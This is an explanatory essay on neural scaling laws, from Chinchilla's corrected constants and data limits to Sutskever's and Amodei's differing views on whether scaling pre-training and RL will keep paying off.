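In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any extra computing budget should go into larger models. Hoffmann's team trained more than 400 models and found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same computation as Gopher, an earlier model four times its size. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a broad exam-style test, and Gopher scored 60.0%.

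But the original constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. Hoffmann's team later confirmed that its own fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2,085.43 and b = 0.3658.

For a model of Chinchilla's size, the formula gives a loss of 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.974. Doubling both the parameters and the data takes four times as much computation and lowers the loss to about 1.940. The model's average uncertainty falls from that of a choice among 7.2 equally likely tokens to that of a choice among 7.0. The avoidable part of the loss, above E, falls by 22%. Halving that part would take about seven times the parameters and seven times the data, which is roughly 50 times the computation.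 More size and data always help under this formula, but each further improvement takes much more computation than the last.

The advice to increase parameters and data together has held up well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the main results hold under three ways of counting the parameters. But the advice is for getting the lowest loss from a given training budget, and developers who expect heavy use of a model often train a smaller one for longer because it is cheaper to run.

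The case for the formula itself is weaker. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that it often fits the data significantly worse than alternatives and lacks theoretical support. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for curves that fitted each of four published sets of training runs at least as well as the curve the standard method had picked. At 300 times the computation of the largest run, estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146 among curves for the same set.

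Forecasts over that distance can still succeed. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, the Marin team, which develops open models, registered a forecast in advance for a 25-billion-parameter model. They used 300 times less computation than the final training run and predicted its loss to within 0.2%. However, Mlodozeniec and Frei's result means that a close fit to small models does not guarantee an accurate forecast for a large one.

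### Lower loss and success at a task

People usually want a low loss because they want a model that can translate, write programs or answer questions. But the loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a skill that matters for one token in 10,000 hardly affects it.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, performance got worse, went up and down, jumped suddenly, was too noisy to predict or showed no trend. The pattern could also depend on how researchers ran the test. On a set of common-sense questions, performance rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which used some of the same training data but offered a different number of answer choices.

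Loss still matters. Lourie and his coauthors also cite evidence that models with the same loss tend to perform about equally well, even when they differ in size. But it is hard to predict how a lower loss will affect performance on a task, partly because of how tasks are scored. If a task takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 50% of the time, it will complete the whole task about once in 1,000 attempts. At 90% per step, it will succeed 35% of the time, and at 95%, 60%. The documentation for one of Marin's models, Marin Community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* (2026), similarly warns that in smaller models, strict test scores stay near chance while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly.

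### What "guaranteed" can mean

No failure can count against the claim that a big enough network with enough data will succeed unless someone says in advance how much is enough. Otherwise, a defender can always answer that the network should have been bigger or had more data. The counting argument gives such a number only for the gap between training error and test error, and there is no such number for whether SGD will reach a low training error.

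When deep learning has seemed not to work, the set-up has sometimes been to blame. Sutskever recalled that for many years researchers believed SGD could not train deep networks from random starting weights. They had been making those weights too small. If each layer halves the signal, less than a thousandth is left after ten layers. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) give a recent example in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They trained small language models with different settings, such as the size of each adjustment to the weights. They could see no scaling law when they tried only 4 combinations of settings for each model size, but they got an accurate one with 256. Someone who had stopped at 4 would have wrongly concluded that scaling does not work for small models.

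Parity is different because a computer can generate as many examples as needed, so nobody can blame a shortage of data. Sutskever avoids the difficulty by saying that SGD can train large networks "on problems that occur in practice". But he gave no test for whether a new problem is of this kind, and he admitted that it is "impossible to predict" whether a deep network will solve a given problem. He said only that you can often make this prediction when a network has already solved a similar problem.

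This admission is hard to reconcile with the word "guaranteed". Without the guarantee, the hypothesis becomes a recommendation to try a large network first, because it has worked on many problems that looked just as hard. Sutskever came close to saying this in the interview with Beyer, where he conceded that you might not solve a problem perfectly but said you could definitely do better than without deep learning. That claim is still sweeping, but people can test it one problem at a time by comparing a deep network with the best alternative.

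## How the claims fed the belief in scaling, and how Sutskever later revised them

The success claim spread quickly as advice to try a large network first. In August 2015 Sutskever told Beyer that "everybody knows" you solve a problem by getting a lot of data and training a big neural net. He was exaggerating, but teachers and colleagues were soon repeating the idea.

### Written records and later memories

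Sutskever also made the claim in 2015 on the podcast Talking Machines, in an interview that Interconnects transcribed in *Ilya on deep learning in 2015*. He said that deep networks can do so much that a simple learning algorithm gets good results whenever there is a large dataset. He called his translation work "mainly a technicality", because it applied the same approach to sequences of varying length. But he also said that training had "no mathematical guarantees whatsoever", and that its success was an empirical fact.

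Guerzhoy and Zhang (2018) were still presenting both claims to students in Toronto in *Success is the only possible outcome*. Like Guerzhoy's 2016 lecture, theirs used slides credited to Sutskever. They put the title in quotation marks, but the credit doesn't show whether the phrase is Sutskever's own. In an undated talk on VoiceTube, another researcher said that his colleague Sutskever "keeps saying, bigger is better".

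Other leading researchers thought data, large models and computing power were not enough. At the same conference a year after Sutskever's talk, Hinton, Bengio and LeCun (2015), in *Deep Learning*, listed four requirements for progress towards AI. Three were lots of data, very flexible models and enough computing power, which Sutskever would have accepted. The fourth was powerful priors, meaning good built-in assumptions about how the world is organised. Bengio had raised the same point in a comment under Sutskever's essay.

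The evidence for Sutskever's influence at OpenAI, which he co-founded in December 2015, comes mostly from people's recollections. Dario Amodei, who worked there before co-founding its rival Anthropic, described that influence in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*. Amodei met Sutskever just before OpenAI began, and recalled that one of the first things Sutskever told him was "The models, they just want to learn."

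In Andrew Ng's group at the Chinese company Baidu, Amodei had already seen a speech recognition network improve consistently as he added layers, trained it for longer and gave it more data. He assumed that this was specific to speech. By this account, Sutskever's remark persuaded him that the pattern was general, and he later saw it in robotics and in the video game Dota.

Amodei was recalling a conversation from about eight years earlier, and at least one of his later recollections has a detail wrong. In early 2026 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei*, that he wrote an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" in 2017, when OpenAI's first GPT language model had just come out. But OpenAI didn't publish that model, GPT-1, until June 2018.

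He remembered that the document listed about seven things that matter. They included computing power, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, and a training goal that keeps working at any scale. The last two items on his list concerned numerical stability. Sutskever's closing slide had mentioned only the size of the network and the dataset. Most of the additions are things people have to get right before a bigger network and more data help.

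### From labelled pairs to raw text

The 2014 translation system learned from 12 million pairs of sentences, and each pair required a human translation. Most tasks have far fewer labelled examples. In 2015 Sutskever could not see how to do without labels. He told Beyer that unsupervised learning was "mysterious", and he could not say what people should want from it. A low error is the goal itself when a network learns from labels, but without them it can only learn something that might help with a later task.

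Sutskever did suggest a test for unsupervised learning. A computer could process many unlabelled YouTube videos and then learn to recognise objects from labelled examples. If the videos made it more accurate than it could otherwise have been, the unsupervised learning had worked. He said that nobody had achieved this yet.

Predicting the next word removed the need for labels because the text itself contains the answers. The French half of the translation system already worked this way, except that it also received the 8,000 numbers that represented the English sentence. Without those numbers, the formula for translation becomes a formula for text in general:

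$$p(y_1,\ldots,y_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_1,\ldots,y_{t-1})$$

A sentence of 20 words provides 20 training examples with known answers, and nobody has to translate or label anything. Training can use the same method as before, with far more examples.

In his December 2024 talk, Sutskever returned to the 2014 slide on the "main idea", which was about autoregressive models. He said that others had built such networks before, but that his team's was arguably the first whose makers really believed that predicting the next token well enough would give them whatever they wanted. In 2011, he, Martens and Hinton had already trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in text from Wikipedia and other sources, but researchers still lacked evidence that a network trained this way would be much use for other tasks.

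Amodei told Patel in 2023 that predicting text well requires other abilities. To predict the word after "two plus two equals", a model has to do the sum. To continue a story in which Chuck removes an item while Mary is out of the room, it has to work out what Mary believes. Amodei was convinced by GPT-1, which Alec Radford and his colleagues at OpenAI first trained to predict text, a stage now called pre-training, and then adapted to other tasks with a little further training. This was close to the success that Sutskever had described to Beyer, but with text instead of videos.

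The range of text mattered as well as the amount. Amodei recalled that GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of literary writing and did not generalise well. OpenAI trained its successor, GPT-2, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. A model could now continue a list of house sizes and prices, roughly performing a linear regression that nobody had taught it. The GPT models also used a different type of network, the transformer, which can draw directly on distant words. Amodei thought that an LSTM would have improved at a different rate.

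The meaning of the guarantee also had to change. In supervised learning, success meant doing well at the task in the training data. A large language model trained on enough text will predict similar text well, but people want it to answer questions or write programs. Amodei said developers were "a little bit lucky" to get these abilities from predicting the next word, and that there was "no guarantee" of it.

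### Who first said that scale wins

The scaling hypothesis is the view that using larger networks, more data and more computation is the main route to more capable AI. In 2024 Sutskever described his old closing slide as "arguably the beginning of the scaling hypothesis". The word "arguably" is needed because others had said much earlier that data matters more than cleverness.

In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft tested how well several learning methods could choose between easily confused words, such as "to", "two" and "too", after training on up to a billion words of text. The methods kept improving as the text grew, and the extra data mattered more than the choice of method. In 2009 Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira of Google argued that simple models with a lot of data beat more elaborate models with less. These papers anticipated Sutskever's claim about big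 datasets, but they were not about making neural networks bigger.

Ng was making neural networks bigger before 2014. On his website, *Deep Learning and Unsupervised Feature Learning* describes a project he founded at Google that trained a network with over a billion parameters, more than two and a half times as many as a single 2014 translation network had. The network was trained on 16,000 processor cores and learned to detect cats from unlabelled YouTube videos. Quoc Le, Sutskever's co-author on the translation paper, was the lead author of the 2012 paper on the cat network. The cat network needed no labels, so in that respect it was closer to GPT than the translation system was. But three years later Sutskever told Beyer that unsupervised learning had still made no profound difference to any important application.

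Sutskever's own contribution was to promise that a big network trained on a big dataset would succeed at nearly any problem. His slide was among the earliest bold statements of the scaling hypothesis for neural networks, but it didn't quantify the claim, as scaling laws later did.

### What Sutskever kept in 2024

NeurIPS gave the translation paper a Test of Time award in 2024, and Sutskever went through the old slides in his talk. He thought the idea that had held up best was connectionism, the belief that artificial neurons are enough like biological ones for a large network to do what people do. His reservation was that the brain reconfigures itself from little experience, whereas the best training methods need about as many data points as the network has parameters.

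Sutskever was more guarded about the success claim, saying it had come true "if one is charitable". The claim needs a charitable reading because researchers changed the network design, the data and the training goal along the way.

Sutskever told the audience that one engineering choice from 2014, pipelining, had not been wise. His team had put each layer of the LSTM on its own GPU, so that one GPU could start on the next word while another was still finishing the previous one. This made training about 3.5 times faster with eight GPUs, less than half of the ideal eightfold gain.

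Sutskever's main prediction was that pre-training as people knew it "will unquestionably end". Computing power keeps growing through better hardware, better algorithms and larger clusters, but the data does not, and he compared it to a fossil fuel because there is only one internet.

Sutskever had hinted at this the month before. According to *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall*, he told Reuters, "Scaling the right thing matters more now than ever." Reuters also reported, citing three unnamed sources, that major laboratories were having delays and disappointing results in trying to outperform GPT-4, which was then almost two years old.

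The success claim always required a very big dataset, so a shortage of text does not refute it. But the shortage means developers can't keep meeting that requirement in the same way.

### How much text is left

Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public text written by people is about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If trends continued, they expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032.

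The scaling laws show why the stock of text runs down so quickly. The full stock is about 214 times the 1.4 trillion tokens used to train Chinchilla in 2022. If parameters and data grow in equal proportion, a model trained on all of it would also need 214 times the parameters, and therefore about 46,000 (214 × 214) times the computation. If computation quadruples every year, the amount of text has to double every year, which would take training from Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens to the full stock in less than eight years.

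Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on fresh text, but that further repetition soon becomes much less useful. Four passes would provide two more doublings, or two more years at the same rate. The sceptical case in *Will scaling work* is that repetition, images, video and more efficient algorithms each give a one-off improvement, while the need for data grows exponentially. On that essay's assumptions, AI would need 100,000 times more data than seems to exist.

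Developers can also train on synthetic data, which models generate. The supply is unlimited, but a model trained on its own output also learns its own mistakes unless something filters them out. Filtering is easiest where a computer can check the result, for example by running a program. In the 2024 talk, Sutskever said that working out what synthetic data should mean was a big challenge.

Another option is reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a problem, receives a grade and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to good grades. RL needs problems and a way to grade the answers, rather than more text. Sutskever also pointed to using more computation when the model answers, for example in a long chain of thought. OpenAI's o1 model, released in 2024, combined this with RL.

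In 2023, Amodei had told Patel that a data shortage would probably not block progress, since there were many sources of data and many ways to generate more, but he declined to give details. Developers did find ways to continue, partly by changing the method, which is compatible with Sutskever's prediction about pre-training "as we know it".

### The age of research

Sutskever went further in November 2025, in Patel's interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take a few years. He said it was now the age of research again, "just with big computers". His dates are loose, since a year earlier he had told Reuters that the 2010s were the age of scaling.

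Sutskever thought scaling had appealed to companies because it was a low-risk investment. A company that bought more computers and data knew it would get a better model, whereas research might produce nothing. As a result, everyone did the same thing, and there were more companies than ideas. He agreed that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference, but doubted that it would transform everything.

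New ideas may not need the largest computers. Sutskever noted that the 2012 ImageNet network used two GPUs, and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Patel replied that the transformer became standard only after people tested it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. Scale therefore still matters in his view, as the way to find out which ideas are good.

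Sutskever's main complaint was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A model can do very well on hard tests but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Patel agreed that a student who did nearly as well after 100 hours of practice would have the better career. Sutskever suspected that companies make the problem worse by choosing RL tasks that resemble the public tests.

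Evolution might explain why people learn some things so quickly. Teenagers can learn to drive in about ten hours, but they start with eyesight that evolution has been improving for millions of years. Sutskever did not think evolution could explain how people learn mathematics or programming, which are too recent for it to have shaped. He concluded that people probably have a better way of learning, and that machines could have it too.

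Sutskever said there might be an obstacle if "human neurons do more compute than we think". That possibility calls into question the weak premise of the ten-layer claim, that artificial and human neurons are similar. Less than a year earlier, he had presented this similarity as the idea that had best survived. He was still confident in deep learning, though. When Patel suggested that a certain quantity might be hard for a network to learn, Sutskever called this a "lack of faith in deep learning".

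Within days he qualified what he had said in the interview. According to The Decoder (2025), he wrote on X that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing.

### The case that scaling still pays

One of the strongest replies came from Oriol Vinyals, Sutskever's other co-author on the 2014 paper and a leader of Google's Gemini project. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, a week before the Patel interview appeared, Vinyals wrote on X that the model had improved because of better pre-training and better training afterwards. He called the jump from Gemini 2.5 as big as any the team had seen, and said he saw no walls ahead. Sutskever acknowledged in the interview that Google seemed to have found a way to get more out of pre-training. Vinyals's post is good evidence that pre-training was still improving models in 2025.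 However, it doesn't show whether the gain came from more data and computation or from better ways of using them, and Google has an interest in praising its own model.

In 2026 Amodei made a broader case, telling Patel that pre-training was still giving gains and that RL scaled in the same way. Scores on mathematics contests and many other tasks rose by a similar amount each time the length of RL training was multiplied by the same factor. Each further gain of the same size therefore takes more training than the last. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* argues that the cost of scaling up RL is already becoming prohibitive, partly because models learn less from RL than from pre-training with the same amount of computation.

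Amodei accepted that how people learn is a puzzle, since models train on trillions of tokens and no one hears trillions of words, but he guessed that the puzzle doesn't matter. He reasoned that a model starts from random weights, so its training has to do some of what evolution did for people, and that once trained, it can learn quickly from what is in its context. He expected RL to repeat the history of GPT-2, moving from narrow tasks to a wide range of them and then to general ability. He was least sure about work that is hard to check, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars.

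The two men disagree mainly about whether breadth of training will make up for inefficient learning. Both men's companies depend on the answer. Amodei's company sells models built by scaling, while Sutskever's, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), had raised $3 billion by the time of the 2025 interview to pursue a different approach that he would not describe.

By July 2026 Sutskever was ready to scale again. He said in the announcement of a partnership with the chip maker NVIDIA (2026) that SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up", which fits his remark to Reuters about scaling the right thing. NVIDIA invested in SSI, and NVIDIA's new systems are to increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) quoted a commentator who speculated that SSI would concentrate on lean models that keep learning from their users.

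Models have meanwhile improved enormously, so it was wrong to conclude from the talk of 2024 and 2025 that progress was about to stop. In 2023 Amodei said models were only beginning to prove relatively simple theorems. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students whose problems require full proofs. In early 2026 Amodei told Patel that models were beginning to do PhD-level and professional work, and had gone further in programming. The strongest models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

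These results do not show that scaling pre-training alone would have been enough. *AGI, ASI, A*I* (2026) points out that reasoning models and tool use arrived after GPT-4, and asks where the field would be if researchers had decided then that they needed nothing else. The collection also quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who puts only about half of the lab's effort into scaling.
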